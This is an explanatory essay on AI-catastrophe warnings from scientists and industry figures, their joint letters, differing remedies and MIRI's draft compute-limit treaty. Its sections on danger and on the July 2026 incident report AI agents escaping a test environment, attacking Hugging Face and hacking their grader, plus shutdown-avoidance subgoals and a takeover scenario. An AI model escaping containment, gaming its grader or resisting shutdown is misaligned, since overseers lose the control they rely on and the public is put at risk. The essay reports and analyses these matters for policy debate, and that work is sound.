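# What scientists who warn of AI catastrophe want done, and whether their disagreement weakens them

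## Who are the warning scientists, and what danger do they agree on?

Since 2023, several well-known AI researchers have publicly warned that advanced AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Some of them invented methods used in today's AI, and some run the companies that build it. They want governments and companies to act, but they ask for different measures.

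Four proposals from the autumn of 2026 show how much the remedies differ. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed slowing the growth of AI's abilities without halting it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied the same month that slowing down is the wrong idea. According to a summary of his article by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), he wants developers to prove a new system safe before they release it, as the makers of a new airliner must. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematical statistician Olle Häggström likened Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and braking from 90 km/h to 50. "You need to stop the car!" he wrote, and he thinks each company should stop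 whether or not its competitors do. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China, as Lifland explained in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

All four agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about what governments or companies should do about it. These scientists are trying to become what scholars of international relations call norm entrepreneurs, people or groups that try to persuade states to accept a new standard of proper conduct. It is an open question whether people can do that while they disagree about what the standard should be.

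### The people

The best-known names are senior academics. Geoffrey Hinton did much of the founding work on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, and won a Nobel Prize in 2024. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Hinton. Russell co-wrote the textbook from which a generation of students learned AI, and Fortune (2026) reported his warning that the big technology companies are gambling with the future of the species. His alarm has grown since an interviewer first asked him about the threat, when he compared it to his worry about climate change. Four years later he answered, "It feels quite a lot closer" (*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, 2025). Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who turned to AI research, co-founded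 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Andrew Yao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, won the Turing Award in 2000 and is among the most senior computer scientists in China.

A smaller group of researchers works outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is self-taught, has written about the danger since the early 2000s, long before most academics took it up. He and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and started the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027*, a scenario he wrote with co-authors, predicted that the race to build AI smarter than people would end in extinction or in an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040*, a later work from the project, lays out their preferred course,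 which is to delay such AI until 2040.

Some of the warnings come from people inside the AI companies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer (Mitchell, 2026, *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears*). Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend. Amodei trained as a biologist and was working on AI's risks by 2016, years before he helped to found Anthropic. Jack Clark, another of its founders, came to AI from journalism and is included here more for his position than for his research. In his newsletter, Clark writes that the world is in the early stages of "the singularity", a period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them. Someone could accept that claim about speed without expecting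 a disaster.

These insiders build what they warn about, and Amodei notes that his warnings have brought accusations of hype. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic shortly before its planned stock-market listing, says the fear is sincere. He wrote that executives and senior researchers choose measured words for the press, but that he has heard the same people express fear in private. This is one man's account of private conversations, though it is hard to see what a company preparing to sell shares would gain from it.

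Several researchers belong to more than one of these groups. Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026. Geoffrey Irving has worked on safety at OpenAI, at Google DeepMind and for the British government. Evan Hubinger is a safety researcher at Anthropic.

### The danger they agree on

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the shortest statement of the diagnosis, a single sentence: reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures signed it, including the heads of the top American laboratories, according to AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026). Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Amodei all signed.

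The sentence contains no proposal for a law, agency or limit of any kind, which is probably a large part of why so many people could sign it. Some of them later asked for more by signing other letters. The signatories also did not say how extinction would come about, how likely it was or when it might happen. They have addressed those questions separately, in writing and in speech, and their accounts overlap a good deal.

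The scientists worry that the next few generations of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, might lead to superintelligence. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It could result in a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI that acts against their interests.

Hinton argues that an AI could act against people's interests without any malice. A capable system that is given a goal works out intermediate goals that help it get there, and some of these are useful for almost any purpose. For example, a system achieves nothing once someone switches it off, so avoiding that becomes a subgoal whatever the original task was. People who might switch it off are then an obstacle. An AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", Hinton said in remarks that Ma (2026) reported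 in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. He added that present systems mainly pursue the goal they are given, and that human well-being comes second at best.

Most of the group consider the matter urgent because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors with less and less human work at each step. Amodei describes it as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI to write data-filtering code or to make their chips run calculations more efficiently. At the other, a model would build its successor, and that one the next, with no human intervention or understanding. He wrote in November 2026 that AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon. He believes that AI's growing share in building the next generation is the main reason progress has sped up so sharply since about the summer of 2026. He sees a danger that AI's capabilities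 will grow faster than people's ability to understand and control them.

These scientists often cite an event from that summer, when a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Amodei's account, nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, which had nothing to do with their task. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the agents also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking the book's anniversary, dates the first breakouts inside OpenAI to May and criticizes the company for being only partly open about them at the end of July. Hinton counts the episode among things that people dismissed as fantasy a few years ago.

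Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so the incident is evidence of how such systems can behave but, by itself, little evidence of how much harm they could do. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Christiano thinks something much worse is plausible over about the same period: a swarm gains control of the company that made it, copies itself out, spreads through the internet and overthrows the US government. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, describes Christiano's scenario from a podcast interview and adds that Christiano stresses how uncertain the timing is.

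Nearly all of these scientists warn of loss of control, and the remedies they propose mostly address that danger. Amodei also lists serious economic disruption and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and Hinton has mentioned lethal viruses designed with AI.

### How likely, and how soon

The scientists agree less on how likely catastrophe is and how soon it could come. In September 2026 a BBC presenter asked Hinton about a colleague's estimate that AI has a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within ten years. He replied that 10 percent did not seem unreasonable, that it would be silly to say 1 percent, and that nobody knows how to make a good estimate. He was surer that the danger is getting closer. *"AI教父"辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reports that he first thought it was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten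 or less. A month later he told the *Guardian* that the chance of extinction was 10 to 20 percent, this time over the next few decades.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that this number rests on neither science nor research. Hinton answered that he was not making a prediction. He wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, and nobody would get into a car that had a 10 percent chance of rolling over, as 凤凰网 reported in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). This more or less grants Huang's point about where the number comes from. It doesn't give Huang much, though, because a person with no sound basis for saying 10 percent has no sound basis for saying zero either. (The same goes for Hinton's brisk dismissal of 1 percent.)

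Other researchers have given their own estimates, though not all of the same event. Hubinger's became public through a post on X that the BBC reported, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Irving (2026) gave his in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, and Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto with his, which Wells (2026) recorded in *Driverless*.

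| Who | What would happen | By when | How likely | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | More than 10% | Slashdot |
| Amodei, 2025 | Catastrophic harm to humanity | No period stated with the figure | 25% | *We could coexist with superintelligent AI* |
| Irving, October 2026 | Everyone dies because of the development of smarter-than-human AI | No period stated with the figure | About 50% | Irving |
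| Christiano, November 2026 | AI systems take over | Within three years | "High risk" | Wells |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Everyone dies, if anyone builds superhuman AI | No period; depends on its being built | Near certain, in words | Yudkowsky and colleagues |

The "how likely" column does not rank the scientists by pessimism, because their estimates are for different events. Christiano's event is a takeover, which he defines as AI systems pursuing goals and getting to "call the shots", while any person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after. But a takeover that left everybody alive would still count for him, though not for Hubinger or Irving. Amodei's "catastrophic harm" is an even looser category.

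The claim by Yudkowsky and Soares also differs because it is conditional. Suppose, for simplicity, that only superhuman AI could kill everyone. Then the overall chance of that outcome is the chance that somebody builds it, multiplied by the chance that everyone dies if somebody does. A reader who fully accepts the book's argument but thinks governments have an even chance of stopping construction in time would put the overall chance at about 50 percent, the same as Irving's figure, though Irving may have reached it by quite different reasoning.

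Amodei distrusts such probability estimates for a related reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he objects to picturing AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how people build the technology, and that the right choices could make it very small. On that view, his 25 percent estimate is better read as a guess about how people will behave than as a property of the technology.

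The differences between their risk estimates matter little for some purposes. Russell holds that the acceptable risk of losing control of a superintelligent system is about one in 100 million per year. Hinton's 10 percent, spread evenly over ten years, is roughly 1 percent a year, a million times Russell's limit. Anyone who accepts that limit would find the present course intolerable whether the risk was 10 percent or 50 percent. Differences in timing seem to matter more, because a remedy that takes five years to negotiate would be too late for someone who expects a takeover in three.

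### Scientists who reject the diagnosis

Other researchers of equal standing think the danger is remote or misconceived. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, argues that a superintelligent machine would have no built-in desire to preserve itself, since evolution gave that drive to animals and nobody need give it to a computer. Hinton answers this with his account of subgoals, in which the drive need not be built in if it follows from wanting to achieve anything else. They still disagree about whether engineers can reliably set goals and limits that keep the drive from arising, and LeCun is confident that they can.

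Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. On this view, even very capable systems will take decades to spread through the economy because organisations and laws change slowly, and people will keep control by ordinary means during that time. Those who believe in fast recursive self-improvement will answer that software that breaks into other companies' computers can affect those companies even if they never adopt it.

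People often confuse the dispute over whether the danger is real with the dispute over remedies. A scientist who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to support Amodei's slowdown, while Häggström thinks the danger is so great that a slowdown is hopelessly inadequate. A minister who counts both as experts against the plan has learned nothing about whether AI is dangerous. The same distinction applies to politicians. Donald Trump, who has called fears of an AI catastrophe "fake", rejects the danger itself rather than a particular remedy. Even a warning movement united behind a single proposal would still have to persuade him that the danger exists.

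## What have they been willing to sign together?

The one-sentence warning of May 2023 contained no request, so the signatures show only a shared diagnosis. Many of the same people have also signed texts that do contain requests, and those are better evidence of which remedies they can all accept. Still, someone who signs an open letter would presumably rather see its request granted than refused, but may privately want something much stronger, or something else.

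### Two calls to stop

The Future of Life Institute organised the two most drastic requests. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, according to EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*. The letter contained no precise test for resuming training. The closest it came, in a sentence quoted by the Longterm Wiki, was to say that powerful systems should be developed only once "we are confident that their effects will be ..." and their risks manageable, without specifying who "we" were.

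Bengio and Russell signed the letter. Elon Musk was the only head of an AI company who did, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, and he incorporated his own AI company, xAI, the same month. Hinton, who was still at Google, did not sign. Yudkowsky explained in *Time* that he did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

The second call came on 22 October 2025. The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* want a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It should stay in force until most scientists agree that the work can go ahead "safely and controllably", and until there is also "strong public buy-in". By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed this one, but in its first weeks no leader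 of an AI company did. (A later draft treaty fills in what such a ban might involve.)

### Rules to have ready in advance

Other groups asked governments to prepare rules before they need them. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* on 20 May 2024, proposed requirements that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain levels of capability and relax if progress slows. Its 25 authors, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Yao, wanted developers to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They also wanted governments to be prepared to license the most capable systems and to halt their development until adequate protections exist.

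This movement is not only Western. Since October 2023, Yao and other senior Chinese researchers have met Western colleagues at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of small, invitation-only meetings. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists different signatories for different statements. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed those from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, and Tegmark signed only the one from Oxford.

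The requests also changed. In Beijing, in March 2024, the participants listed red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that should be forbidden whatever their benefits. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In Venice that September, Fortune (2024) reported, they wanted countries to set up authorities that respond to AI incidents within their borders and cooperate with each other. In the long run, they also wanted a new international body to prevent dangerous models. The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 dealt with AI systems that deceive people or escape their control, and *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes the resulting statement.

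Red lines came up again in September 2025, when the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people signed it, urging governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. They offered examples but left the choice of lines to governments. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, but not the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

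### After the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, news broke that OpenAI models had left a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its records and found that several of its models had similarly got into three organisations' systems, as the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* recounts. Three more joint texts appeared over the next three months.

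The earliest, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July, signed by employees of frontier AI companies. They want the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed "to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). Amodei, Clark and Pachocki signed, as did Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival, Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

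The breach was the occasion for this letter but perhaps not its cause, since the text doesn't mention it and Anthropic had published research in June that pointed to a need for the same tools. The breach may better explain how many people signed, though they were a small share of staff. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduced a tally that put them at about 10 percent of employees at Anthropic, 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind, with the best-known people much more likely to sign than the rest. On the first day 267 of the 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names even though the request was very mild, according to the copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*.

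Two months later Pachocki and Clark joined Hinton and Bengio in writing a paper from a University of Cambridge programme on AI policy. They warned that automated AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress take months or less. Part of their evidence was Anthropic's figure that AI systems completed 26 percent of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent five months earlier. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reported that they also stressed that such an explosion is far from certain. Shortages of computing power or diminishing returns could prevent it.

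Their proposals are much more detailed than the July letter. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the summary by GovAI, an AI governance research centre, lists auditors stationed inside AI companies, compulsory reports on how far research has been automated, a limit on how fast capabilities can grow, and the option to shut down high-stakes experiments. It also includes international agreements to slow down if necessary, and tools to verify them. According to iNews24 (2026), a Korean news site, the paper has 22 authors, who want a way to reduce or suspend development work that fails to meet safety standards.

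On 13 October 2026, 420 researchers published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They want organisations to keep any AI model capable of cyberattacks disconnected from the internet by default. An international body would set standards for safely giving such models more access. Developers would have to report every failure to contain a model to this body, which would record the failures and eventually make them public. The signatories come from 34 countries and include Hinton and Bengio. LeCun did not sign it. He has argued that the recent breaches mainly reflect bad engineering, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

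That letter opens with an unusually frank attempt to build a coalition. It accepts that the breaches can be read either as evidence that alignment matters or as an irresponsible lapse in ordinary security practice, and it recommends work on both alignment and security. A security expert who thinks talk of extinction is silly could therefore sign it comfortably. One signatory, David Lie of the University of Toronto, said the letter was drafted after conversations with people in both fields, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026).

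| Date | Text | Request | When the restriction would end | Signatories | Leading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months; no precise test | More than 30,000 | Bengio, Russell and Musk signed; Hinton and Yudkowsky did not |
| October 2023 to July 2025 | International Dialogues on AI Safety (four statements) | Red lines, national AI authorities, later an international body | No common condition | Small invited groups | Yao, Zeng and Fu took part; signatories varied by meeting |
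| May 2024 | *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* | Rules that tighten as AI improves; readiness to license and to halt | When adequate protections exist; rules relax if progress slows | 25 authors | Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Yao; no head of a frontier AI company |
| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | An enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026 | No provision for lifting | More than 200 at launch | Hinton, Bengio and Zaremba signed; heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not |
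| October 2025 | Superintelligence Statement | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public buy-in | 71,390 by July 2026 | Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed; no AI company leader had by the end of October 2025 |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" | US support for tools to pace automated AI development | No restriction requested | 1,324 by 2 August | Amodei, Clark, Pachocki and Sutskever signed; a letter for company staff, so not one for Hinton or Russell |
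| September 2026 | Cambridge paper on an intelligence explosion | Oversight inside companies; ways to slow or stop automated research | When developers meet safety standards | 22 authors | Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Clark |
| October 2026 | Open letter on AI and cybersecurity | Isolate cyber-capable models; create an international standards and incident body | When other containment methods allow safe access | 420 | Hinton and Bengio signed; LeCun did not |

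### Do vaguer requests win more signatures?

Each detail added to a joint statement gives somebody another reason not to sign. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, thinks the July letter was about as explicit as it could be without losing important signatories. He would have liked it to include the word "stop", but accepts that far fewer people would have signed it.

Whether company leaders sign seems to depend on whether a text calls for restrictions. The best evidence comes from the spring of 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement appeared about two months apart and GPT-4 was the most capable model on the market. The heads of the leading laboratories signed the statement, which had no concrete demand, but not the letter, which had one. Hinton also signed only the statement, but his case is weaker evidence because he left Google between the two. The company leaders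 did not sign the later Superintelligence Statement, which again called for restrictions. In July 2026, Amodei signed a request to build tools.

The raw signature counts show the opposite pattern. The calls for a pause and for a ban drew tens of thousands of signatures each, while the extinction statement had hundreds. But anyone could sign the first two, and only company staff could sign the July letter, so the counts mostly reflect who was allowed to sign. The variety of signatories is a better measure of breadth, but even by that standard several of the texts don't fit the hypothesis.

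The Superintelligence Statement has the widest political range of the eight. Its signatories include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), also lists a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope. They could all back a ban partly because the statement, though drastic, is vague and specifies no agency, technical threshold or penalty. The simple hypothesis does not distinguish between how drastic a request is and how vague it is.

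The red lines call also fits the hypothesis poorly, for a different reason. Its signatories left the content of the lines almost entirely open, which should have made it easy for company heads to sign, but they didn't. The October 2026 letter poses the opposite problem, because its signatories made a quite specific demand for immediate action, yet they came from 34 countries and from two research communities with different views of the danger.

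The Cambridge paper is probably the hardest case, because its proposals are long and concrete, and some would bind the companies that employ its authors. It may have been easier to sign because its authors wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) noted in *The window for action may close*, and because they offered most of the measures as examples. An author could therefore support the paper while disliking, say, the speed limit. Still, its 22 authors worked on the text together, which is different from a thousand people clicking on a form.

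The burden a request places on signatories explains this record better than its vagueness does. The heads of AI companies signed when a request would burden their companies little in the near future, and mostly refused when it would have stopped their work. The university researchers who make up most of the October list would not have to pay for isolating anyone's models. Vague wording makes a request easier to sign because it hides the burden or postpones it. The Cambridge paper doesn't fit this explanation well either, but it fits better than it does with vagueness, since a speed limit that binds every competitor hurts a company far less than slowing down alone.

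These eight texts aren't a random sample, so they can't settle the matter, and the world changed while people were signing them. Amodei may have signed in 2026 because the wording was mild or because he had become more worried, and we can't tell which from his signature alone. Mild wording also puts off some people who want a stronger statement. It kept Yudkowsky from signing the pause letter, and his co-author Soares went through the July letter clause by clause and called it "a far cry from real candor", though he was glad it existed.

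Still, it is fairly clear that the senior academics and the company insiders agree that governments should be able to see what is happening inside the companies, and that the world should have the means to slow AI down if it must. More than 200 participants in a Nobel laureates' assembly took much the same position in the summer of 2026, calling for efforts to enable a coordinated slowdown. Apart from the pause letter, which Musk signed, academics and company leaders have not jointly signed any demand for an immediate slowdown.

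### One text, several remedies

The press release for the Superintelligence Statement contains contradictory descriptions of the proposal. Russell wrote, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think could cause human extinction. Tegmark said that "experts want to ban it". The release's headline uses the word "prohibition", and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported it as a ban until the technology is safe.

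Russell has a point, because "forbidden until shown to be safe" and "allowed only if shown to be safe" are logically the same rule, and nobody describes testing new medicines as a ban on medicine. His reading fits the condition about scientific consensus well but the condition about public buy-in poorly, since a drug company that has proved its product safe does not also need the public to want it. Without public buy-in, a developer could satisfy every safety requirement Russell might set and still face the prohibition.

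Other signatories differ about whether anyone should ever lift the ban. Bengio wrote of what scientists must work out "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which suggests that people might reach it with enough care. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines immoral and completely unnecessary. If scientists reached a consensus that superintelligence was safe, Bengio could support going ahead, while Moore would presumably still object.

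The signers may not have the same technology in mind. The press release defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the page that people signed describes the companies' goal as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" of them. If a system beat every person at two thirds of cognitive tasks, a ban based on the press release would cover it, but one based on the signed page would not.

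The signatories of the July 2026 letter disagree at least as much. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and reported that "they don't want a pause" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The comments some of them published are more varied. Dean Ball, of OpenAI, does not know whether slowing down will ever be necessary and wants a plan in case it is. Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, believes that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Their colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI signatory is against stopping at all.

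They also disagree about who should act. The letter is a request to the US government, but John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, said he hoped the laboratories would begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in, according to the Chinese science news site 科学网 (ScienceNet, 2026). The site also reported that Amodei wanted an independent agency, modelled on the American aviation regulator, with the power to block the release of a dangerous model.

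Some of the ambiguity was deliberate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Soares suspects that the phrase "address emerging risks" is meant to make readers think of models that break out of test environments, while letting signatories take it to mean machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the drafters made the phrase as ambiguous as they could, but thinks they were right to, because people who disagree about the danger can still agree to prepare for it. This works until the tools exist and somebody has to decide whether to use them. At that point, Gao and the colleague who opposes stopping may well give opposite advice.

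## Who wants superintelligence banned, and how would a ban be enforced?

The Superintelligence Statement called for a ban without explaining how one would work. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, have drafted a treaty for one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles that would stop the training of more capable general-purpose AI worldwide, possibly for decades. The treaty is severe for reasons that Yudkowsky and Soares set out in a book.

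### Why they think only a halt will do

The argument starts with how developers make modern AI. To build a large language model, engineers arrange billions of numbers, called weights, into a repetitive mathematical structure, and an automated process adjusts the weights until the outputs score well. Because nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, a programmer can't look for a faulty line when it misbehaves, as they could with an ordinary program. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted", and a critical review in Lawfare identifies this as one of the main sources of danger in their account.

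This matters because many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training, and developers can't write the goal they want directly into the weights. Scher and colleagues point to models that exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. The OpenAI agents that tried to hack their grader in 2026 fit the pattern. Such behaviour is a nuisance in a weak system, but on this view a superintelligent one would pursue its unintended goal too effectively for people to stop it. It might kill people to prevent them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that took no account of their survival.

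Supporters of a ban argue that testing can't establish beforehand whether a superintelligence would be safe. While a system is too weak to overpower anyone, its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do once it could. After that point, a failed test may leave nobody alive to learn from it. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), Soares stressed that people don't get retries with superintelligence.

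This is probably the most contestable step. If abilities grow gradually, each system is only slightly stronger than the last one tested, so people should learn something about it from the earlier tests. The argument depends on a fairly abrupt change in what a system can do without being caught or stopped. Recursive self-improvement could produce such a change, but whether it would is uncertain.

Scher and colleagues conclude that a halt has to cover every country, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up.

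Critics dispute different steps of this argument. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* accepts that AI will give people new capabilities but argues that Yudkowsky and Soares wildly overestimate how much power AI would have and underestimate how easily people could keep control. Many researchers in the industry agree that superintelligence would be powerful but think they can learn to give it good goals.

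Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt. That premise is much easier to accept than near certainty, but it isn't enough to justify a ban. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, and thinks strict licensing would cut it to 0.1 percent, might well prefer licensing. Scher and colleagues reject licensing because they think nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI. So the case for a ban over other remedies depends more on pessimism about alignment than on the 10 percent figure.

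Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force officer and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, doubts that AI is on course to cause extinction. He still thinks the book's proposals deserve serious consideration, according to *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the book's website.

### What the draft agreement forbids

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would limit the computing power used to train an AI. They would prefer to limit what the AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it. A developer can calculate the computing power in advance, and more of it has generally produced more capable models.

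Inspectors can also find the hardware that supplies computing power. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines needed to produce them. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips is hard to hide because it uses about as much electricity as a small city.

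The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and the limits are on the total number of operations in a training run:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), new training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must hand over its code and data for review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. It may use only techniques on an approved list.
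- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without asking.
- People may go on using models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, but may not give them more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.

The draft treaty would ban new training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a level developers had already passed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that predates the draft, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were above the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows where the danger begins. The treaty's technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the limit. It wouldn't have to prove what a violator intended, because the draft treats any unauthorised training beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

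Enforcing any of this requires knowing where the chips are, so the draft also limits how many chips anyone may keep together unobserved. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Its owners keep the chips and can use them to run existing models.

The limits on training and on clusters are linked because the computation in a training run equals the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in FP8, a low-precision number format. Scher and colleagues assume that training achieves half of that speed, or about 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip. Sixteen chips would then perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and take roughly 630,000 seconds,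 or 7.3 days, to reach 10²² operations. Reaching 10²⁴ would take a hundred times as long, about two years.

The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to *Trends in AI*, a statistics page that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. The last column applies the same arithmetic to Colossus 2, on the generous assumption that all its chips could work on one job just as efficiently.

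| Training computation | What the draft restricts above this level | Time on 16 H100s | Time on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | New training needs approval and monitoring | 7.3 days | 7 seconds |
| 10²³ FLOP | No further training of pre-treaty models | 73 days | 1 minute |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No new training | 2 years | 11 minutes |

The eleven-minute figure is a good reason to keep inspectors permanently on site. The 73-day figure looks like a weakness in the plan, because it means somebody with a strong pre-treaty model and 16 unregistered chips could break the limit on further training in about ten weeks. Scher and colleagues say it would be "somewhat impractical" to spend two years training an illegal model on unregistered chips, which seems right, but further training of an existing model is much faster. They allow that the cluster limit may have to fall to eight chips, which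 would stretch the ten weeks to about five months.

### Better algorithms and the ban on research

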